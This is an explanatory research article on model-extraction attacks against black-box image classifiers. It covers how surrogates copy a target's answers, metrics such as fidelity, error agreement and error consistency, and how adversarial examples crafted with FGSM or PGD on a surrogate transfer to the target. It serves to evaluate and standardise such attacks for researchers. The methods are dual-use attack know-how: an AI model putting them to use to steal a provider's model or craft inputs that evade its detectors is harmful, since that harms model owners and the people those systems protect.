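# Prediction consistency in model stealing and the transfer of adversarial examples

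## Model stealing, surrogates and adversarial examples

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is an attack on a machine-learning model whose owner keeps its workings private but lets other people use it. The attacker sends the model inputs, records its answers, and uses them to build a second model that answers in much the same way. Attackers may want the copy to do the original's job or to prepare a further attack, typically an input that looks ordinary to a person but that the original gets wrong. For such an attack, a copy that shares the original's mistakes may be more useful than one that is simply good at the job. Prediction consistency is the aim of matching a model's answers, whether they are right or wrong.

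### A classifier behind an interface

The target $f$ is the model under attack, and the surrogate $g$ is the attacker's copy. The target here is a classifier, which takes an input $x$, such as an image of a handwritten digit, computes a probability for every class, and picks the most probable class. An interface may return only that class (a hard label) or the probabilities (a soft label). Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five levels of access, from the top label alone up to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

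The attacker cannot see the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its training data. Security researchers call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, where the attacker can read everything. Each input sent to the target is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make. The budget matters because providers charge for queries, cap them, or notice when one customer sends too many. Copying the model's file off a server does not count as extraction, a distinction that *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes explicitly.

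In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's cloud machine learning services. At the time, Amazon, BigML, Google and Microsoft all returned precise probabilities along with the label. For a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature plus a constant, each probability gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. The attacker can therefore recover a model with $d$ features, with high probability, from $d+1$ random queries. Extracting a digit classifier on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Extraction still worked when the service returned only labels, but it needed up to 100 times as many queries.

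Large neural networks are harder to solve for directly, and most published attacks train the surrogate instead. The attacker collects inputs, gets the target's label for each, and fits $g$ to those labels. The attacker cannot query every possible input, because a digit image of 784 pixels with 256 grey levels can take $256^{784}$ forms. So $g$ has to generalise from a sample, and it may generalise differently from $f$ on the inputs that $f$ gets wrong.

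Suppose that $f$ classifies handwritten digits and labels a blurred 4 as a 9, though a person reads it correctly. One surrogate, the accurate copy, labels the image 4, while another, the faithful copy, labels it 9.

### Adversarial examples

The blurred 4 is an accident. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term and posed the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ with $m$ pixels between 0 and 1 and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

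$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

Here $f(x+r)$ is the predicted label. Small changes in the right direction were enough to cause errors. One of their digit classifiers, a network with two hidden layers, misclassified every image after changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

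Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why crafted changes have more effect than noise. The model computes a score $w^\top x$, where $w$ holds one weight for each of $n$ pixels. If an attacker may move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the score rises most when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is now the average magnitude of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have equal magnitude, random signs typically shift the score by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 times smaller for 784 pixels.

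A neural network is not linear, but over short distances it often behaves as if it were, and its gradient plays the part of $w$. Let $L_f(x,y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as $f$ gives less probability to the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L_f(x,y)$ records how fast the loss changes with each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step uphill:

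$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L_f(x,y)\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, this single step gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network an error rate of 89.4%. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but people can still read the digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker fixes a set $S$ of allowed changes, for instance all changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, and iterates

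$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L_f(x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. The attack recomputes the gradient at each new point $x^t$, so it can follow a curved loss surface more accurately than a single step can. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

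Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if they cause any wrong label. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the label he wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it. For example, he might perturb a clean 4 so that $f$ labels it 9.

These experiments are old and used small networks, but the weakness persists. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as widespread across architectures and applications, and notes that stronger attacks have broken many proposed defences. Theoretical work also continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

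### Why a black-box attacker wants a surrogate

FGSM and PGD both need $\nabla_x L_f$. Computing it by backpropagation requires the network's architecture and weights, which the attacker cannot get through the interface. Hard labels provide little information about the gradient, because a small change to one pixel almost always leaves the label the same. The attacker can estimate the gradient from soft labels, but the naive method needs one extra query per pixel, or 784 extra queries per gradient for a small digit image.

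A surrogate gets round this because the attacker has every weight of $g$. He computes $\nabla_x L_g$ in place of $\nabla_x L_f$, runs FGSM or PGD on his own machine, and sends the result to $f$. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using only hard labels and none of the target's training data. They trained a surrogate on synthetic inputs labelled by the target, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which then misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they had made on the surrogate. They stress that they chose queries to bring the surrogate's decision boundaries, the places where the predicted class changes, close to the target's, rather than to make the surrogate accurate. An adversarial example transfers when the two models respond alike to the same small change, so an attacker has reason to care more about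 whether the surrogate agrees with the target than about whether it is correct.

Attackers can also craft adversarial examples without a surrogate by querying the target directly. NIST describes attacks that estimate gradients from the target's probabilities, and others that use only its labels to search along the decision boundary. Recent versions typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. These attacks must query the target again for each new input they perturb, whereas an attacker with a surrogate trains it once and can then craft and test any number of inputs in private. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly notes that an attacker can study an extracted model offline, beyond the reach of the original's access controls and usage limits. For someone who wants to fool one classifier once, training a surrogate may well take more work than attacking the target directly.

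### What counts as a good copy

The strongest imaginable goal is to recover the target's exact weights. Jagielski and colleagues rule it out for the common kind of network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged (ReLU networks). One can multiply everything that flows into such a unit by some positive number and divide everything that flows out by the same number, and no input will ever reveal the difference. They define three goals that an attacker could reach, at least in principle. Writing $f(x)$ for the full vector of outputs, functional equivalence requires

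$$g(x) = f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } x.$$

Fidelity asks for agreement on inputs from some stated distribution $D_F$. Their general definition allows any measure of similarity between outputs, but in practice they compare top labels, so that

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D_F}\big[\arg\max g(x) = \arg\max f(x)\big].$$

Task accuracy leaves the target out altogether and compares $g$ with the true label $y$ on the task's own distribution $D_A$:

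$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\big[\arg\max g(x) = y\big].$$

Fidelity depends a good deal on the choice of $D_F$. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, draw a target's boundary as a line through a scatter of points, with a second line beside it that classifies every point the same way. The second line has perfect fidelity on those points, but it is not functionally equivalent to the first, because the two would classify a new point between them differently.

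If the target never erred, fidelity and accuracy on the same inputs would be the same number. Once it errs they conflict, since on the blurred 4 a copy can match the target or match the truth, and cannot do both. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 digits and $f$ gets 980 of them right. A copy that gets all 1,000 right has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 98%. A copy that repeats every answer of $f$ has those figures the other way round. More generally, let $a$ be the target's accuracy. Where $f$ is right, the copy can score on both counts at once, and where $f$ is wrong it can score on one at most, so

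$$\text{accuracy} + \text{fidelity} \le 1 + a.$$

A copy that labels the blurred 4 as a 7 scores on neither.

When the target is accurate, a surrogate's accuracy and fidelity can differ only slightly. Jagielski and colleagues trained a target on photographs of house numbers to an accuracy of 97.36%, then trained a surrogate with the target's labels for 4,000 of the images. The surrogate reached an accuracy of 97.07% and a fidelity of 97.61%. Both figures are high, but an attacker can't tell from either one how many of the target's mistakes the surrogate repeats, so fidelity needs to be broken down and corrected for chance agreement.

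Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) survey more than 100 papers on attacks and defences in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. They classify attacks that steal a model's behaviour by their goal. One goal is a copy with the "same level of effectiveness" as the target. The other is prediction consistency, which means that the copy's prediction should match the target's on any sample, so if $f$ misclassifies an input, $g$ should misclassify it too. They divide this second goal by the type of input tested. Consistency on real data concerns natural inputs, like the blurred 4, while consistency on crafted data concerns inputs made by an attack procedure, such as a clean 4 after twenty steps of PGD.

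Taken literally, "any sample" would make prediction consistency the same as functional equivalence. The survey applies the definition more loosely and counts a paper under prediction consistency if it reports fidelity or transferability, which is the number of adversarial examples made for $g$ that $f$ also misclassifies. Transferability is a weaker test than the definition suggests. If the attacker perturbs a clean image of a 4 until $g$ labels it 9, and $f$ labels it 7, the attack has transferred even though the two models disagree. Only a targeted attack requires the same wrong answer from both models, so in this example it would fail unless $f$ also returned 9.

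### The thief and the rehearsal

Jagielski and colleagues say the choice between accuracy and fidelity depends on whether the attacker's motive is theft or reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without paying to build or use one. Tramèr and colleagues noted that in 2016 Google let model owners charge other users from $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and anyone who extracted such a model could stop paying. A thief would choose the accurate copy, because copying the target's mistakes, such as misreading the blurred 4, would make the model worse at its job.

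A reconnaissance attacker uses a copy of the target to prepare further attacks, such as finding inputs that fool the target or learning whether a particular record was in its training data. The copy is useful to the extent that it predicts the target's outputs, including its mistakes. If the target misclassifies a blurred 4 but the copy classifies it correctly, she would wrongly discard that input as harmless. She would also waste effort on inputs that the target handles correctly if the copy makes mistakes that the target does not. She has reason to measure fidelity on perturbed inputs as well as natural ones, because she plans to send perturbed inputs to the target.

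NIST records that researchers got past the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real one. Attackers outside the laboratory may not go to such lengths. In another case that NIST cites, investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without optimising anything against a model.

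## Measuring agreement, including agreement on mistakes

Fidelity counts agreement both on inputs the target classifies correctly and on inputs it misclassifies. Any competent classifier for the task will agree with the target on most of the inputs the target gets right. An attacker who wants to predict the target's failures needs agreement on its mistakes, but an accurate target makes so few mistakes that they barely affect fidelity.

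### Splitting fidelity in two

Let $a$ be the target's accuracy on a labelled test set. Let $r_c$ be the share of the target's correct answers that the surrogate repeats, and let $r_w$ be the error agreement, the share of the target's mistakes on which the surrogate gives the same wrong label. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = a\,r_c + (1-a)\,r_w.$$

Suppose the target's accuracy is $a = 0.92$, and a copy agrees with it on $r_c = 0.97$ of the inputs the target gets right and $r_w = 0.45$ of those it gets wrong. The copy's fidelity is $0.8924 + 0.0360$, or about 0.93. A copy that is always correct has $r_c = 1$ and $r_w = 0$, so its fidelity is 0.92. The two fidelities differ by less than a percentage point, but if the target makes 80 mistakes on 1,000 test images, the first copy repeats 36 of them and the second repeats none.

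Fidelity alone doesn't determine error agreement either. If a target has an accuracy of 92% and a copy has a fidelity of 93%, the error agreement could be anything from 12.5% to 100%. Knowing the copy's own accuracy narrows the range, but it can still be wide. For Jagielski and colleagues' house-number models, the two accuracies and the fidelity together put the error agreement between about 20% and 60%.

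One more number settles it. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, report what they call joint accuracy, the share $J$ of inputs that both models classify correctly. With it,

$$r_c = \frac{J}{a}, \qquad r_w = \frac{\text{fidelity} - J}{1-a}.$$

Both formulas need true labels to identify the target's errors. Fidelity needs only the target's answers, which may partly explain why papers report it much more often than error agreement. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues lists other names for fidelity, including "extraction accuracy", "label prediction match", "similarity" and "agreement".

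### How much agreement chance produces

Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can agree on anything from 80% to 100% of them. If they never fail on the same input, they disagree whenever either one is wrong, which is 20% of the time, so they agree on 80%. If they fail on the same inputs, they agree on 100% when they always choose the same wrong label and on 90% when they never do.

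Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors fall near the bottom of that range. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) points out that both are right on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of inputs. Both are wrong on 1%. If the models have 50% accuracy instead, both are right on only 25% of inputs by chance. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy even when the models' errors are independent.

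Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction, which they needed in order to compare image classifiers with human observers. They note only whether each model is right or wrong on each input. The observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. For independent models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected overlap is

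$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and error consistency is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For two models of 90% accuracy, the expected overlap $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If their observed overlap is 0.94, then $\kappa = 0.12/0.18 = 0.67$. For two models of 95% accuracy, the expected overlap is 0.905, so the same observed overlap gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.37. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses the 0.905 figure to argue that raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

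Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret $\kappa$ in a way that suits model stealing. Suppose that one model copies the other's outcome, right or wrong, with probability $p$ and otherwise behaves independently with the same accuracy. The observed overlap is then $p + (1-p)\,c_{\text{exp}}$, and substituting this into the formula gives $\kappa = p$. A model that copied two thirds of its successes and failures from the other would therefore have a $\kappa$ of about 0.67.

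This reading holds only when the two accuracies match. When they differ, the less accurate model must fail on some inputs that the other gets right, which limits how high $\kappa$ can be. If a copy has 98% accuracy and its target has 90%, $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.31. If exactly one of the models is perfect, $\kappa$ is zero regardless of the other's accuracy. The always-correct copy above therefore has an error consistency of zero, despite its 92% fidelity.

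Error consistency measures whether two models fail on the same inputs, but ignores which wrong label each gives. Two models with 90% accuracy that fail on the same inputs but always choose different wrong labels have a $\kappa$ of 1 and an error agreement of 0. (Goel and colleagues illustrate this flaw with two models that are always wrong, but in that case the formula divides zero by zero.) Shared failures may be enough for an attacker who only needs the target to be wrong, but not for one who needs a particular wrong answer.

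*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) fills the gap with a companion measure, misclassification agreement. It keeps only the inputs that both models get wrong, measures how often the two give the same label, and corrects for chance with a formula of the same form. The chance term is based on how often each model gives each wrong label overall. This probably understates how often unrelated models agree, since a model that misclassifies a picture of a cat is more likely to label it "dog" than "truck". Goel and colleagues built another extension for comparing errors between language models, which uses the models' probabilities as well as their labels.

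Formulas for chance agreement assume that models make mistakes independently, but real networks don't, even when neither was copied from the other. Among standard networks trained on the same large photograph collection, Geirhos and colleagues found error consistencies as high as 0.793, with the highest between two networks of different architectures. A better baseline for a surrogate is therefore a control model trained on the same inputs with their true labels. If the control repeats as many of the target's mistakes as the surrogate does, then training on the target's answers did not increase the number of mistakes they share.

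### Surrogates copy right answers better than mistakes

The most detailed evidence on error agreement comes from *Attackers Can Do Better*. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three target models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One was SimpleNet, which has about 5 million weights. The other two were ResNet-34 networks, which have about 21 million weights each. One ResNet-34 was trained from scratch, and the other started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

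The attacks on each target covered 180 configurations, and the targets returned only hard labels. The surrogate was a SimpleNet trained from scratch, or a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. The query images came from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10 (a harder collection with the same classes) or from an image generator. The query budgets were 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000. The attacker used one of four query methods: random selection, active learning (which selects the images likely to improve the surrogate most), adding adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate, or active learning combined with those adversarial examples.

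The table gives the results on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for surrogates with the target's architecture and 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries.

| Target | Target accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where the target is right ($r_c$) | Error agreement ($r_w$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

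Each of the three surrogates repeated at least 94% of its target's correct answers, but none repeated much more than half of its target's mistakes. The contrast was greatest when the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The reported percentages imply that this target misclassified 639 test images, and that its surrogate gave the same wrong label to 135 of them, a different wrong label to 52, and the correct label to 452. The surrogate's accuracy was 96.67%, three points above the target's, so it would suit a thief who wanted an accurate model but would be a poor guide for an attacker who wanted to know where the target fails. The error consistency between the two models works out at 0.36.

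Mistakes are much harder to copy than correct labels, and Oliynyk and colleagues observe that the randomness of training shows up mainly in the mistakes. A correct label usually follows a pattern shared by thousands of other images, so a surrogate would probably learn it even without the target's outputs, whereas a mistake may depend on quirks of one training run. The choice of queries may also have contributed. The attacker here sent images from CIFAR-10's training data, and a network usually fits its own training images well, so the surrogate may have seen few wrong labels to learn from.

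Fidelity tends to rise with the target's accuracy because the surrogate matches the target's correct answers much more often than its mistakes ($r_c$ is much larger than $r_w$). Fidelity is 3.3 points higher for the more accurate of the two ResNet-34 targets. If $r_c$ and $r_w$ had stayed at their values for the target trained from scratch, the higher accuracy alone would have raised fidelity by 2.7 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from the target making fewer mistakes, rather than from the surrogate matching its correct answers or its mistakes more often.

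The pattern depends on good query data. With 45,000 CINIC-10 images and a ResNet-18 surrogate, fidelity again rose with target accuracy, from 87.83% to 89.64% to 91.76%. With generated images, fidelity fell as target accuracy rose, from 78.78% to 77.28% to 74.00%. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore advise only strong attackers to attack the more accurate model.

They also call the target's accuracy a limiting factor on fidelity, but it is not a mathematical bound. Fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy $a$ whenever the target's mistakes that the surrogate repeats outnumber the target's correct answers that it misses. In their own data, a ResNet-34 surrogate of SimpleNet reached a fidelity of 91.95%, while the target's accuracy was 91.76%. Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023) found larger gaps in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*. Their smallest CIFAR-10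 target had an accuracy of 83.6%, and ten of the eleven surrogates they trained against it had a higher fidelity, with a maximum of 86.96%. They measured accuracy and fidelity on different halves of the test set, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of three points.

An attacker who ranked copies by fidelity would keep that ResNet-34 surrogate of SimpleNet, because its fidelity is higher than the SimpleNet surrogate's 90.61%. But it repeats only 19% of the target's mistakes (160 images), while the SimpleNet surrogate repeats 44% (359 images). The same reversal occurs with the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, where the SimpleNet surrogate has lower fidelity (91.41% against 93.50%) but more than twice the error agreement (48% against 21%).

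Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that error agreement is higher when the target and surrogate were both trained from scratch or both started from pretrained weights. The reversals fit that explanation, since the SimpleNet surrogates were trained from scratch and the ResNet surrogates were not. But the reversals don't establish it, because the SimpleNet surrogates were also less accurate, and a model that makes more mistakes has more chances to make the same ones as the target.

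These percentages are based on small counts. The pretrained ResNet-34 made only 286 mistakes, so its error agreement of 51.40% has a 95% margin of error of roughly six points either way. Klein and colleagues similarly criticize papers for often reporting error consistency without a margin of error. In their simulations, a 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 test inputs. They recommend resampling the test inputs many times with replacement, recomputing the measure each time, and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

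### Agreement on which inputs

An attacker can compute fidelity on any data at all, including data on which it tells him little about the target's ordinary use.

A ResNet-18 surrogate trained on 45,000 generated images agreed with the pretrained ResNet-34 on 97.50% of held-out generated images, but on 74.00% of the CIFAR-10 test images. An attacker with no real photographs would have seen only the higher figure. An attacker using CINIC-10 would have measured 83.48% agreement on held-out CINIC-10 images, while agreement on CIFAR-10 was 91.76%. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers overestimate their success when their data are simpler than the target's, and underestimate it when their data are harder.

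Natural test images also cover little of the input space. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) discuss attacks on decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. Some branches of a tree may receive no natural test inputs, so a surrogate can get those branches wrong and still have perfect fidelity on the test set. They recommend also testing on points drawn uniformly from the input space if the attacker claims to have recovered the whole function.

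Drawing an image's pixel values uniformly at random produces static. Two networks may each put nearly all static in a single class, and their agreement then depends mostly on whether those classes match. Static also has no correct label, so $r_c$ and $r_w$ are undefined on it. Fidelity on static can support a claim about functional equivalence, but we can learn little from it about the target's mistakes on photographs.

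Crafted inputs need more description because the attacker has selected them. Suppose the attacker keeps only adversarial examples that fool the surrogate. The target then agrees with the surrogate only if it gives the same wrong label, but any wrong label counts as an untargeted transfer. The transfer rate is therefore at least as high as fidelity on the same inputs, so 60% fidelity on crafted inputs is a stronger result than 60% transfer.

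### Counting transfers

The transfer rate depends on which inputs go into the count. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues counts only adversarial examples made from natural inputs that both models classify correctly.

Other ways of counting transfer are common enough to cause confusion. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 test images, the target classifies 920 of them correctly, and the surrogate also classifies those 920 correctly. The attacker perturbs the 920 images, and 600 of the results fool the surrogate. Of those 600, 240 also fool the target, so the transfer rate is 40%. Dividing the 240 by all 920 attempts gives 26%, which is more useful for knowing how often the whole procedure works. If the attacker wanted a particular wrong class and the target assigned it in 90 of the 600 cases, the targeted rate is 15%.

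Now let him perturb all 1,000 images. The target already misclassified 80 of them, and it will probably misclassify most of the perturbed versions too. If it misclassifies all 80, he can claim 320 successes out of 1,000, or 32% in place of 26%. If the perturbed versions of those 80 also fool the surrogate, he can claim 320 out of 680, or 47% in place of 40%. In general, if the true success rate on inputs that the target gets right is $t$, counting every input gives

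$$a\,t + (1-a).$$

An attack that achieves nothing still scores 8% against this target, and it would score 30% against a target with 70% accuracy. Leaving out the inputs the target already got wrong removes the problem.

The size of the perturbation matters at least as much. Larger perturbations generally transfer more often, and large enough ones cause errors even when they are random, so a control with random noise of the same size is worth running. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) collected the settings of 12 model stealing papers that reported transfer. Most used FGSM or PGD, but the maximum perturbation among those using PGD ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. They conclude that the transfer scores are not comparable across attacks, because the choice of perturbation may affect the score more than the stealing method does.

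In the CIFAR-10 study, only 0% to 16% of the adversarial examples transferred, although some of the surrogates had fidelities above 90% on natural images. The attackers used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the surrogate's label. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that these changes were too small to carry over to the target, and expect that examples with stronger perturbations would have transferred more often.

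### What to report

*I Stolenly Swear*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, is the first attempt at a common standard for evaluating model stealing attacks. Its survey of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers found no measure that appeared in all of them. Accuracy was the most common, but a surrogate's accuracy means little unless the paper also gives the target's. *I Stolenly Swear* recommends reporting both accuracy and fidelity, measured on the dataset's full standard test set. For evaluating transfer, it refers researchers to the literature on adversarial examples, which offers established benchmarks and stronger attacks.

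They also ask for the number of queries, ideally including any the attacker uses for a validation set, and suggest comparing it with the size of the target's training set. Oksuz and colleagues would also plot fidelity against the number of queries, since a single final figure doesn't show how quickly an attack reaches that fidelity. All of these figures are harder to interpret when the target randomises its answers, because it can then answer the same query differently each time.

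Accuracy and fidelity do not determine error agreement, as the house-number example shows, so a paper about prediction consistency should also report joint accuracy. This requires no further queries if the test images have true labels. The paper should also give the number of mistakes used to calculate error agreement, preferably with a confidence interval. If it reports a transfer rate, it should state the crafting method, the largest allowed change, the rule for choosing the starting images, the denominator, and whether any wrong label counted as a success.

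Comparisons between papers also require attackers with the same knowledge. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's data, the outputs the attacker sees, and whether the surrogate shares the target's architecture. This gives 24 combinations, none with more than 11 of the 47 papers. They also want authors to state which models started from pretrained weights. Only 7 of the 47 papers did so for the target and 18 for the surrogate, so for most published attacks a reader cannot check whether a difference in pretraining might have lowered the error agreement.

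## Why agreement on crafted inputs makes attacks transfer

An adversarial example transfers when both models mislabel the same crafted input. If the surrogate $g$ mislabels an input and the target $f$ gives the same label, $f$ has mislabelled it too. Transfer therefore depends on how often the two models agree on the inputs the attacker sends.

### A lower bound on transfer

Suppose the attacker crafts a set of inputs without changing what they really show, so that a perturbed 4 is still a 4. The crafted inputs fool the surrogate on a share $s$ of the set, and the two models disagree on a share $d$. Every input that fools $g$ also fools $f$ unless the models disagree on it, and disagreements can remove at most $d$ from the total. Writing $f(x')$ and $g(x')$ for the predicted labels and $y$ for the true one,

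$$\Pr[f(x')\neq y]\;\ge\;\Pr[g(x')\neq y \text{ and } f(x')=g(x')]\;\ge\; s-d.$$

With $s=0.95$ and $d=0.30$, at least 65% of the crafted inputs fool the target. The transfer rate counts only examples that fool the surrogate, so it is at least $0.65/0.95$, or 68%.

The real figure could be anywhere from 65%, if the target gives the right label on every input where the models disagree, to 100%, if it is wrong on all of those inputs. The 100% case can happen if the models give different wrong labels on 25% of the set and only the target is wrong on another 5%. Once $d$ reaches $s$, the bound gives no guarantee.

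Low transfer also implies low agreement. In the CIFAR-10 study by Oliynyk and colleagues, at most 16% of the adversarial examples transferred, so the models agreed on at most 16% of the examples that fooled the surrogate.

The bound is little use to an attacker for prediction, because measuring $d$ requires sending crafted inputs to the target, which already shows him which ones work. At best he can test a few hundred and assume that later inputs from the same procedure will give similar results. The bound is more useful for showing that a surrogate should match the target's labels on inputs like those the attack will produce.

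### Targeted attacks need the same wrong answer

For a targeted attack, transfer and agreement are the same thing. Let $t$ be the class the attacker wants, and keep only the crafted inputs that the surrogate puts in that class. On these inputs the target agrees with the surrogate exactly when it also answers $t$, so

$$\Pr[f(x')=t \mid g(x')=t]\;=\;\Pr[f(x')=g(x') \mid g(x')=t].$$

Suppose the attacker has 500 perturbed images of the digit 4 that the surrogate labels 9. The target labels 300 of them 9, 80 as 7 and 120 as 4. The agreement rate and the targeted transfer rate are both 60%. The untargeted rate is 76% because it also counts the 80 images labelled 7, which the target misclassifies but labels differently from the surrogate.

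The gap in transferability between untargeted and targeted adversarial examples can be wide when there are many classes, but it disappears when there are only two, because an input can then be misclassified in only one way. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that Liu and colleagues found untargeted examples to be much more transferable than targeted ones on large datasets such as ImageNet.

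### Matching outputs without matching internals

If the surrogate is functionally equivalent to the target, $d$ is zero and every attack on the input transfers, regardless of how the two models compute their answers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* for a network that turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and outputs the weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. $Q$ cancels in the weighted sum, so the two networks' outputs are identical, and a change to the input has the same effect on both outputs.

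A change $\delta$ made directly to the representation, by contrast, shifts the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, an attack optimised on the first network is as likely to shift the second's output in the opposite direction as in the intended one, and the average size of that shift is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the shift in the first network's output. For a representation of $H = 512$ numbers, that is 3.5%.

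Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 with identical architectures and different random seeds. Changes to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to craft them. They allowed changes of 0.25 or more per value, which is large for photographs. Changes to hidden layers mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. A black-box attacker can't change the target's hidden layers anyway. The result suggests that the attacker's surrogate doesn't need the target's weights or internal representation, provided that it gives the same outputs on the inputs the attacker will send.

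### Perfect agreement on the data

Agreement on natural inputs is no substitute for this, even when it is perfect. Take inputs with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose that all natural data lie on the line $x_2=0$. The target and surrogate are

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x_1),\qquad g(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x_1+3x_2).$$

On the line, the term $3x_2$ is zero, so the models always agree and fidelity is 100%. If the target makes mistakes on natural data, the surrogate repeats all of them, so error agreement is also 100%.

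Both models label the point $(1,0)$ positive. The surrogate's boundary is the line $x_1+3x_2=0$, and the shortest change that reaches it is $(-0.1,-0.3)$, which has length 0.316. A slightly longer step in the same direction makes the surrogate's label negative. The target's label depends only on $x_1$, which has fallen only from 1 to about 0.9, so it stays positive. To reach the target's boundary in this direction, the attacker has to make the change ten times as long, $(-1,-3)$. An attacker who knew the target could use $(-1,0)$ instead, which is less than a third as long.

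The factor of ten is the product of two equal factors. The target's boundary is 3.16 times as far from $(1,0)$ as the surrogate's. The attack also moves in the wrong direction, so each unit of length brings it only 0.316 units closer to the target's boundary, which multiplies the required length by another 3.16.

Natural data can't prevent this because they leave the weight on $x_2$ undetermined. Any surrogate of the form $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+c\,x_2)$ fits them perfectly, and more queries on the line would not narrow down $c$. Two queries off the line, at $(0.1,1)$ and $(0.1,-1)$, would. The target classifies both points as positive, so a surrogate that matches it on both must have $c$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. These points constrain $c$ tightly because they are close to the target's boundary. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are just as far from the data, but they only restrict $c$ to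 between $-1$ and $1$.

The failed attack is also an informative query. The surrogate classifies $(0.9,-0.31)$ as negative and the target classifies it as positive, so retraining the surrogate to match the target there would push $c$ below about 2.9. This correction is small, so an attacker relying on such points would need many rounds. Practical query methods differ in how they choose points away from the data.

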